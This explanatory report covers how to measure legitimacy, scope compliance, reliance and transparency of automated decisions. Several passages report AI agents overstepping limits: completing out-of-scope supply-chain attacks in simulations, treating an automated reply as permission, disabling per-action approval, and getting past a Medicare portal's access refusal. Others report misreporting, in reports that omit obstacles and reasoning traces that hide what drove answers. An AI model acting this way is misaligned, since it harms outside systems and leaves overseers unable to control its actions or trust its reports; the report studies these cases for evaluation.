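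| Relevant facts only | Did the decision depend only on what the rule makes relevant? | Case file and list of inputs | Which facts it used is a fact; their relevance may need judgement |
| Reasons given | Did the person get reasons she could use? | The letter she received | Delivery is a fact; adequacy is a judgement |
| Reviewer with power | Could someone reconsider the case and change the outcome? | Procedures, software permissions, past reviews | Power is a fact; whether the review was serious is a judgement |

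The checks on legal basis and on the rule in force come from the idea of authorisation, and the checks on relevant facts and review come from fair procedure. Democratic control has no row because an assessor can't judge it from a single decision and would have to examine how the rule was made and whether the public could have influenced it.

The checks on reasons and review correspond to stages of accountability that *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws from research on public administration. First the decider gives an account of what happened, next the other side questions the decider and hears the justification, and finally someone reaches a judgement and may impose consequences. An official who can read the file and ask questions but can't change the result provides only the first two stages.

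### Rights to reasons and human review

European law already requires parts of this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

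Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to a decision that a human has signed. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025 the Court decided Case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the GDPR's right of access to personal data entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the data. A copy of the algorithm would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. An agency that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

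Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly and adversely affects them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include deciding whether to grant, reduce or withdraw public benefits.

### One stopped payment

Suppose System B, the benefits system with the good records, stops a claimant's payments on 1 April because she has €10,400 in savings. The limit that day is €10,200, so the result is correct. An assessor goes through the five checks.

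The law lets software prepare such decisions, but an authorised officer has to make them. An officer approved this one, so it seems to have a legal basis.

The decision fails this test because the rule it relied on was no longer in force. The software applied a €10,000 limit that had expired the day before. The mistake made no difference to her, but the same version of the software would wrongly stop the payments of anyone with savings between the old and new limits.

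**Relevant facts only.** The software compared her balance with the limit and used nothing else, but it had chosen her account for review partly because of her postcode. Whether this check covers that choice is a value judgement. An assessor who thinks it is unfair to investigate some neighbourhoods more than others will probably say it does.

**Reasons given.** She received the letter, which says that her savings exceed the limit but doesn't give the balance, the date or the limit. She can't tell whether the office counted her sister's money. One assessor might therefore fail the letter, while another might accept it because it gives the ground for the decision.

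**Reviewer with power.** This check fails because the officer had only two buttons, one to approve the decision and one to send it back to the same software. The failure also casts doubt on the first check, because it is hard to argue that the officer made the decision if the officer could never reach a different result.

The outcome was right, but the decision failed at least two of the five checks. A wrong decision can also pass all five. Suppose the claimant's bank mistakenly reports a balance of €10,400 when she has €1,040. The office applies the current limit, sends her the figures, and has an officer with full powers look at the case before the payments stop. She can see from the letter what went wrong, and she has someone to show her bank statement to.

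### How far assessors agree

Two assessors can both check the same 100 stopped payments independently. The share of cases on which they agree is easy to compute, but it can be high only because nearly every decision passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e the agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each assessor passes a decision, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

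These invented results show why it matters:

| | Relevant facts only | Adequate reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the decision | 94 | 45 |
| Both fail it | 1 | 35 |
| They disagree | 5 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 95% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.60 |

*Disagreements split 3 to 2 in the left column and 10 to 10 in the right.*

The assessors agree more often about relevant facts, but kappa is much lower because two people who passed almost every decision and chose at random which to fail would also agree about 93% of the time. An office most needs to know whether the assessors identify the same failures. In the left column, both assessors failed only one of the six decisions that either of them failed, compared with 35 of 55 in the right column. Kappa can also look unfairly low when failures are rare, so researchers should publish the full counts with it.

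Disagreements about facts and about values need different treatment. If two assessors disagree about which savings limit applied on 1 April, one of them is wrong, and the rulebook will show which. If they disagree about whether a letter gave adequate reasons, they may have different standards. Training can make them agree, for instance by requiring every letter to state the balance, but whoever sets that requirement has chosen a standard and should say so. High agreement shows that assessors apply the standard consistently, but it doesn't show that the standard is right.

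It also helps to hide from assessors whether the decision was correct. Someone who knows that the claimant really had too much money may be more forgiving of a vague letter, and the legitimacy score would then partly measure accuracy.

The sample has to include decisions that nobody appealed, because the people who received the worst letters may be the least likely to appeal. If 100 random decisions contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. Finding some failures doesn't require a sample. If no law allows the office to use software for these decisions, they all fail, and the statute is better evidence of that than the case files.

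### Authority as scope

Most questions about an agent's authority are about scope. A locksmith hired by one homeowner may not open the neighbour's door, however skilled he is, and an agent with permission to test one company's network may not enter another's.

Evaluators can judge task success by the end result, such as whether the right refund reached the customer, and rule-keeping by the record of what the agent did on the way. They need to combine the two for each run, because the separate rates leave something out. Suppose that an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and leaves its scope in 20. If all 20 violations happened in failed runs, it completed 80 tasks properly. If they all happened in successful runs, it completed only 60. In general, with a success rate s and a violation rate v,

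s − v ≤ rate of success within scope ≤ the smaller of s and 1 − v

(and the rate can't be below zero).

*ST-WebAgentBench*, which Levy and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2024 and revised in 2025, tests agents that use business websites. It reports both the ordinary completion rate and the combined figure, "completion under policy", which counts a completed task only if the agent broke none of the rules that applied to the task. For the three agents tested, this rate was on average less than two-thirds of the ordinary one. The 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues reports accuracy and compliance separately. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2's 60.3% accuracy and 94.9% compliance imply that it succeeded without breaking a rule in 55.2% to 60.3% of runs.

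Developers have also begun to report capability and trustworthiness separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on obeying restrictions, separate from its capability assessment. That section covers whether the model respects automatic reviews of its actions, heeds warnings, and leaves a deliberately planted weakness alone when a hacking exercise proves difficult.

A test of rule-keeping needs tasks that the agent can complete within the rules, because an agent that did nothing would never leave its scope. It also needs tasks that the agent can't complete without breaking a rule, where the right result is to stop and report the obstacle. If the agent can always succeed within the rules, it never has to choose between finishing the task and following them, so its perfect compliance is little evidence of what it would do when the two conflict.

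### When nobody has drawn the boundary clearly

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found out how important it is to define what an agent is allowed to do. It was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated computer network, with live internet access so that the agent could download tools. OpenAI reports that the instructions listed the networks the agent could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI intended the agent to interact only with the simulated network, but the instructions didn't specify how it could use the internet. The model took two unsanctioned actions outside the network while looking for a way in. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new".

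The model's actions were outside the boundary that AISI intended, which is what matters to anyone affected by them. It is less clear whether the model disobeyed an instruction, and AISI itself named the missing guidance as a possible contributing cause. Evaluators who want to score breaches of scope as a failing of the model have to write the boundary down before the test and tell the model what it is.

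AISI went further in a test that it published in September. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could affect a real system. The instructions asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. It then looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software that the targets depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results:

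| Model | Runs with a completed attack outside the scope |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the scope to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a target on the simulated internet. Ambiguous instructions may therefore explain some of the breaches, but not all.

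The percentages would fit 14 of 48 runs for Astra, 3 of 48 for Sol and 0 of 48 for GPT-5.5. If so, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra, 2% to 17% for Sol and 0% to 7% for GPT-5.5. Chance would be unlikely to explain the difference between Astra and Sol, but it could easily explain the difference between Sol and GPT-5.5.

A rate of completed attacks also mixes willingness with ability. If two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but one completed nearly all of its attempts and the other completed a fifth, their rates of completed attacks would be about 29% and 6%. GPT-5.5's zero could mean that it was unwilling to cross the boundary or that it was unable to. To measure whether a model stays within its authorized scope separately from how capable it is, evaluators need to count attempts as well as completions. AISI did find that Astra engaged in a range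 of unsanctioned activities more often than the earlier models, which suggests that greater skill isn't the whole explanation.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the other models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission protects others only if the agent waits for a clear answer from someone entitled to give one, but Astra would have earned credit here under a scoring rule that rewarded asking. Outside a simulation, even an explicit yes from the person running the test would not have been enough, because that person has no right to authorise attacks on other people's software.

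AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results, since the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its environment wasn't real. It still thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

### A conflicting result, and a model held back

OpenAI's *Safety Overview* is more favourable to the same model, describing GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Part of its evidence is a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, which the system card describes as based on the company's internal use of its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, reports 34 flags in the more serious categories for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, it switched off the requirement to approve each action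 and then scheduled an automated job. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol, despite its lower total.

Both results can be correct, because they concern different situations. OpenAI's simulation covered ordinary coding work, in which Astra had about 6 serious flags per 10,000 tasks. AISI chose scenarios that resembled past incidents and turned the blocking classifiers off. A company planning to use Astra for everyday programming should give more weight to OpenAI's figure, although at that rate a million tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. For security testing, AISI's figure should get more weight. Neither figure measures the model's general tendency to respect scope, and the ranking of Astra and Sol reverses between the two settings.

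Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in late September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, because the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. A developer can evidently require a model to stay within its authority before releasing it, however capable the model is.

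OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the system card, as thezvi quotes it, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents. The standard of comparison is therefore GPT-6 Astra, the model that completed the most attacks in AISI's simulations. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the institute's hardest simulated network to date. It tested what the models could do inside the permitted area, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is any better at staying there.

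According to the system card, the other shortcoming OpenAI had named got worse. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An official who relies on such a report may approve the next step without learning that the agent had run into a restriction.

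## Does people's trust show that a system deserves it?

An official may trust a system whose reports leave out the obstacles it ran into, because she never hears about them. A survey would record her trust, but she bases it only on what the reports include.

Researchers measure trust either by asking people how much they trust a system or by observing whether they follow its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that the two measures can give different results, since people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust. For example, an official with 60 cases to close by Friday may approve recommendations she doubts.

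Trust in a system may also depend on the people around it. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions. They found that other people influenced trust more than the system's features did, though the sample was too small to show how common this is. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* reports that psychiatrists' ratings of decision support also depended on whether they were told it came from a human or an AI.

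### What makes a decision seem legitimate

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys with 384 to 538 American respondents each. Respondents read 20 to 30 short scenarios about companies' decisions on advertisements, music, videos, hiring and insurance claims. Details such as whether the applicant got the job varied at random. After each scenario, respondents moved a slider to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. The slider's scale, which respondents could not see, ran from −100 to +100.

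| Scenario | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and outcome only | 33 | −4 |
| With a right of appeal | 36 | 18 |
| With race among the factors used | −34 | −44 |

*Average ratings of algorithmic decisions, from Martin and Waldman.*

A right of appeal seems to raise the score for a bad outcome by 22 points, but this probably overstates its effect. The two figures being compared appear to come from separate surveys, only one of which mentioned any safeguard. In that survey, a right of appeal scored about 8 points higher than merely telling people that a computer had decided. Another survey didn't state the outcome, and in it an audit, an impact assessment and professional oversight all scored lower than merely telling people.

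Respondents considered the factors used in a decision as well as its outcome. They rated a good outcome based partly on race 30 points below a bad outcome with no mention of race. They judged human decision-makers almost as harshly as computers. Scenarios that included both the outcome and the factors used averaged −17 when a person decided and −21 when a computer did.

These ratings depend on what the scenario told people. Nobody in the scenarios appealed, so a benefits office whose reviewer can't change a decision could raise its ratings just as much by mentioning a review board in its letters. Respondents could object to the use of race only because the researchers told them about it. Martin and Waldman say that they are measuring perceptions, and that a safeguard's effect on those perceptions doesn't make an automated decision legitimate.

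*Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a master's-level thesis, describes a more recent experiment on Dutch local government that varied task complexity and human involvement. The 164 participants saw algorithmic decisions as less legitimate when the task was complex and when human oversight was absent. This seems to conflict with the American result on professional oversight, but the American survey compared oversight with a notice and used commercial scenarios. The Dutch sample is also small. If each comparison had about 82 people on either side, its margin of error would be about 0.3 standard deviations.

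### Why an explanation can win acceptance

Martin and Waldman cite de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), who theorise that justifying algorithmic decisions could make people see them as legitimate, because people need the reasons for a decision more than a full record of how it was made. For example, someone refused a loan can use the information that she needs more collateral because many borrowers with as little as hers have defaulted. She can dispute that reason, and she knows whom to take it up with. The source code would only overwhelm her or make her suspect that the bank was secretly using different code. Seeing all of the officials' deliberations might also disappoint her, because real decision-making is messier than people expect.

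One objection is that officials can invent good reasons after they have made a decision. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht reply that having to justify decisions in public makes officials weigh them more carefully beforehand. That may improve decisions on average, but it doesn't help a person who receives a convincing letter about a wrong decision. Suppose an office wrongly stops payments to 100 claimants, and 40 of them would appeal after a letter that gives only the result. If a more persuasive letter reduces the number of appeals to 15, acceptance has risen, but 25 more people go without money they are entitled to.

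A useful explanation makes people more likely to accept correct decisions and less likely to accept wrong ones. The claimant whose bank reported €10,400 when she had €1,040 could spot the mistake because the letter gave the figure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. Comparing a balance with a bank statement meets that condition, but checking a forecast of someone's conduct usually doesn't. Explanations can also make users less vigilant by giving a false impression of rigour, according to research reviewed in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*.

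An explanation aimed at a particular defect may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about the fairness of recommendations made parole decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations to control the bias, and they caution that people might respond differently to a real system.

### Measuring reliance

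Researchers can learn more by comparing how people respond when a system is right and when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one.

Suppose reviewers at the benefits office check 100 recommendations on whether to stop someone's payments. The system is right in 80 cases, and reviewers accept 76 of those. They also accept 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Reviewers therefore miss four of every five errors, even though their overall acceptance rate of 92% might look like well-founded trust.

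The reviewers reject eight recommendations, four right and four wrong. Because each case has only two possible answers, rejecting a right recommendation creates a mistake and rejecting a wrong one corrects it. The final decisions are therefore right in 76 + 4 = 80 cases, exactly as many as if nobody had reviewed them. More generally, if a is the system's accuracy, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch and f the share of its correct recommendations that they overturn,

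change in accuracy = c(1 − a) − fa

Here c is 20% and f is 5%, so the same reviewers would have a different effect on other systems:

| System's accuracy | Accuracy after review | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 91.25% | −3.75 points |

*Calculated from the formula.*

A reviewer who improves a poor system's decisions can make a good system's decisions worse. *MDEF-AI* notes that in medicine, two systems with identical technical performance can lead to quite different outcomes depending on how clinicians use them. If reviewers caught only a fifth of the mistakes made by System B, the benefits system with the good records, it would wrongly stop more people's payments than the more accurate System A.

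Over-reliance is also hard to measure precisely when errors are few. If reviewers accept 16 of 20 wrong recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for their acceptance rate runs from about 58% to 92%. A system that is right 99% of the time would make only ten errors in 1,000 cases, so an office might have to plant wrong recommendations to find out whether its reviewers notice them.

None of these figures shows whether the system changed anyone's mind. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may have dropped a correct judgement, or she may have made the same mistake herself. To tell these apart, researchers ask for a judgement before showing the recommendation. The results for the 100 cases might be:

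| System | Reviewer's first judgement | Cases | Ended up agreeing with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 |

Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the right answer when the AI gives correct advice, here 16 of 20 cases, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI gives wrong advice, here 4 of 14, or 29%. The reviewers would have been right in 74 cases on their own. The system's advice made their decisions more accurate, but no more accurate than the system's own.

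Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. In 20 of them, participants decided before seeing the advice. Committing to an answer first discourages people from following advice blindly, so these studies may underestimate over-reliance in offices where the recommendation appears first.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Expert reviewers can miss a large share of errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had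 good reason to trust the system after the first ten cases, but that trust didn't help them recognise the later errors.

An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to clinical practice. But the problem also occurs outside simulated AI. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drug treatment. The mammogram experiment implies much higher rates than a quarter, which suggests that an office can't use a figure from another setting to estimate how well its own reviewers will do.

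Evidence from a court is also discouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared a judge's decisions with and without recommendations from the PSA, a risk score that can recommend cash bail. The recommendations did not significantly improve the decisions, and the judge did not reliably pick the right ones to override. This matters for laws that treat human review as a safeguard, because a reviewer with full legal power to change a decision may still not recognise when to change it.

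Making people think before they see a recommendation might help. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* discusses an experiment at Harvard by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times in four. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make an initial choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button first. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing. When the advice was wrong, the results for identifying the ingredient were:

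| | Followed the wrong advice | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than those who had no advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that an initial judgement works better than a delay. Across all questions, people identified the ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Those in the forcing designs may have rejected some good advice along with the bad.

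The same experiment tested whether trust ratings predict sensible reliance. When identifying the ingredient, participants who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong suggestions, but not significantly more of its right ones. An employer who used a trust survey to pick reviewers from this group would have tended to favor the worse ones.

Later results on forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. The Harvard experiment also found weak evidence that such people benefit less. Forcing cut over-reliance by 20 percentage points among those who enjoy thinking hard and by 13 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Who Does What?* cites work in which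 forcing may have made people more inclined to defer to automated advice.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted positive effects on appropriate reliance in seven, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Cognitive forcing was among the more successful methods, while showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they are weak evidence about officials who decide similar cases every day. Participants in the Harvard experiment also disliked cognitive forcing. Communications of the ACM quotes the view that professionals may tolerate it when the stakes are high, but an office would have to check whether its reviewers still made serious initial judgements after a hundred cases.

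### When trust is worth measuring

Public trust matters in its own right. RAND argues that in a democracy, algorithms need some public acceptance to become part of decision-making. If eligible people stop applying for benefits because they distrust the software, the benefits office has a problem even if the software works well. A trust survey can reveal this, and interviews can then establish whether people object to the system, the officials or the benefits rules.

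Trust ratings can also show whether people can tell good systems from bad. Researchers could ask officials to rate several systems whose defects the researchers already know. If a system that omits failed checks from its reports scores 6.1 out of 10 and an otherwise identical system with complete reports scores 6.2, the officials can't tell them apart. The researchers could then show the officials the underlying logs and ask again. A wider gap in favor of the system with complete reports would mean that seeing the logs had made the officials' trust better informed.

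## How can one measure whether others can see what a system did and why?

Logs can help an official decide how much to trust a system only if they cover what the system did. An outsider may know that a system acted, what it did, or why. A claimant whose payment fails to arrive knows only that something happened. If the office's log shows her that software closed her case on 1 April, she knows what it did, but she may still not know whether it did so because of her savings or her postcode.

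| What an outsider wants to know | Measures |
|---|---|
| That the system acted | Share of actions that are in a log and attributable to a particular system; time until someone detects an unintended action and tells those affected |
| What it did | Share of past decisions that an outsider can reconstruct from the record |
| Why it did it | How often the stated reasons match what drove the decision |

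Cranefield and Oren report that research on accountability uses "accounts" to mean either detailed information prepared to a fixed standard, as in an auditor's accounts, or a story that justifies someone's conduct. A log is closer to an auditor's accounts, while a reasoning trace or a letter to a claimant is closer to a story.

### What the log leaves out

A log can't show which actions are missing from it, so an assessor has to compare it with another source. For example, a bank's records might show that an office's software stopped 1,000 payments last month, while the office's log contains 930 of them. If 850 of those entries identify the software version and the officer responsible, then 85% of the 1,000 actions are both logged and attributable.

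Nobody has a full list of what an agent does on the internet. Two partial lists can still give an estimate, in the way that biologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next:

estimated number of actions = (entries in log A × entries in log B) / entries in both

If the agent's log holds 900 actions, the network's log holds 600, and 540 appear in both, the estimated total is 900 × 600 / 540 = 1,000 actions, and the agent's log covers 90% of them. The formula assumes that the two logs miss actions independently. If both stop recording when the agent leaves the monitored network, they will miss the same actions, and both will look more complete than they are.

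People may also see an action without connecting it to the harm it caused. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* describes a disk-cleanup tool with an option to remove a machine's swap file, which serves as reserve memory. The resulting failures could look like almost anything, and one user took "a couple of days" to trace a failure to that option.

### Reconstructing past decisions

To measure whether outsiders can tell what a system decided, an assessor can take a random sample of past cases, hide the outcomes, and ask someone from outside the office to work them out from the rest of the record. The share they get right needs a correction for chance, as agreement between assessors does. If the office continues payments in 90 of 100 cases, an outsider who gets 94 right with the record has gained only four of the ten answers that someone who always guessed "continue" would miss:

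gain from the record = (0.94 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.4

The outsider should also have to name the facts and the rule that led to the outcome. System B applied an expired savings limit to the claimant with €10,400 but still reached the right outcome, so someone who reconstructed only the outcome would have missed the error.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused the agent access to certain information and that the agent found a way around the refusal. Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)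 summarises, make it possible to time what followed:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff start work on the email | 84 |
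| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Some reports date the access to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States, which makes the time to 10 September 84 days instead of 83.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the break-in and at least 29 more to notify the agency. It found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI therefore had some record of the break-in but did not notice it for weeks. The Australian government's systems didn't detect it either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

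Time to disclosure depends on when measurement starts and ends. If it starts at discovery, a company that rarely reviews its logs can look prompt. If it ends when the company sends a message, it leaves out the time before anyone can act on that message. OpenAI, for example, emailed a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The email waited there for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts".

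Services Australia has often been slower itself. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an official audit showing that, of the 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years, it reported 117 (71%) at least 50 days after learning of them. The comparison is rough because those breaches involved personal information, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that its agent had accessed any. Human institutions can also fail to record why they did something. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the same audit found no documented reason for the agency's decision to stop matching data under the relevant statute.

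According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent deleted data or kept its access. Such a finding depends on how complete the logs are, because a log that covers 90% of an agent's actions can't rule out either one in the other 10%. The Australian government has started its own forensic investigation.

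Average detection times also exclude undetected incidents. Suppose that agents break into ten systems. The owners discover six of the break-ins after 10 days each, and the other four are still undiscovered after 200 days. The average for the known cases is 10 days, but the average for all ten will be at least 86 days. Evaluators can avoid this problem by staging a known number of harmless unauthorised actions and recording how many the monitoring staff notice and how quickly.

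### Duties to record and to disclose

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Six months would have been long enough for a review like OpenAI's, which found the Medicare access within eight weeks, but not for a claimant who discovers after a year that the office miscounted her savings. The logging duty covers events, and a separate right to an explanation covers the reasons for a decision.

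Australia also plans to require disclosure. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government has accepted all the recommendations of its review of the Medicare incident. Legislation planned for 2027 would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose them. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents.

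Developers also publish little about how they test their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 agents, using public information and correspondence with the developers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. An index like this measures what developers publish, so a developer could score badly despite keeping excellent logs, or publish a long safety report and still be unable to reconstruct what its agent did.

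### Why reading a record is not enough

Suppose that two systems each write to a claimant, "We stopped your payments because your savings exceed the limit." One system compared her savings with the limit, while the other stopped the payments because of her postcode and produced a sentence that officials usually accept. The letters are identical, so reading them cannot show which system gave its real reason. Polished wording may even be a reason to trust an explanation less, since a system that learns what reviewers approve of will learn to write that.

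Records of human decisions have the same weakness. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* discusses felony sentencing in Virginia, where a ticked box on a form recommended an alternative punishment for low-risk offenders. Judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, as long as the sentence stayed within the guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants. Researchers could find this disparity only by comparing many cases, and even then they could not tell why a judge had chosen any particular sentence.

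### Changing one input

Researchers can test a model's explanation by rerunning the model with one input changed, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention that input. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

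A single rerun proves little, because a model may give different answers to the same question by chance. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, therefore compare rates over many runs. If p₁ is the share of runs that reach a given answer when the input is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis in 50% of runs when the prompt gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. R is then 0.10/0.50, or 20%. In at least a fifth of the correct runs, the patient's sex must have helped the model reach the answer. The true share may be higher, because it may also have influenced runs in which other evidence would have been enough. The researchers then count how many of the correct runs have a trace that uses the patient's sex in its reasoning, and divide:

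monitorability score = the smaller of 1 and (share of traces that use the input / R)

If 2% of the traces use the patient's sex, the score is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. The score can't show which traces are at fault. Of 100 runs with the patient's sex in the prompt, 50 are correct, but about 40 of those might have been correct without it, and any trace that omits it could be one of the 40. The method therefore tests a system's traces as a group and can't establish whether the reasons in one claimant's letter are the real ones.

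In their main experiment, Bürger and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One task was to choose among ten thyroid conditions from details such as age, medication and laboratory values. They usually generated at least 1,000 reasoning traces for each version of a case. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry headed "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason. Another language model labeled what each trace used, and its labels matched the researchers' own about 93% to 95% of the time.

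These omissions persisted when Bürger and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a trace. They were testing a 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues that earlier failures came from tasks a model could do without writing anything down, so that the trace justified an answer the model had already reached. Emmons and colleagues expected a reader to be able to follow the reasoning when a task requires the model to write it out.

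They also checked whether the model could have added the missing factor after finishing the written reasoning. They took traces written without the patient's sex and inserted that information at the point where the model had settled on an answer. Sex then had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine entry had about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the same written reasoning that left it out.

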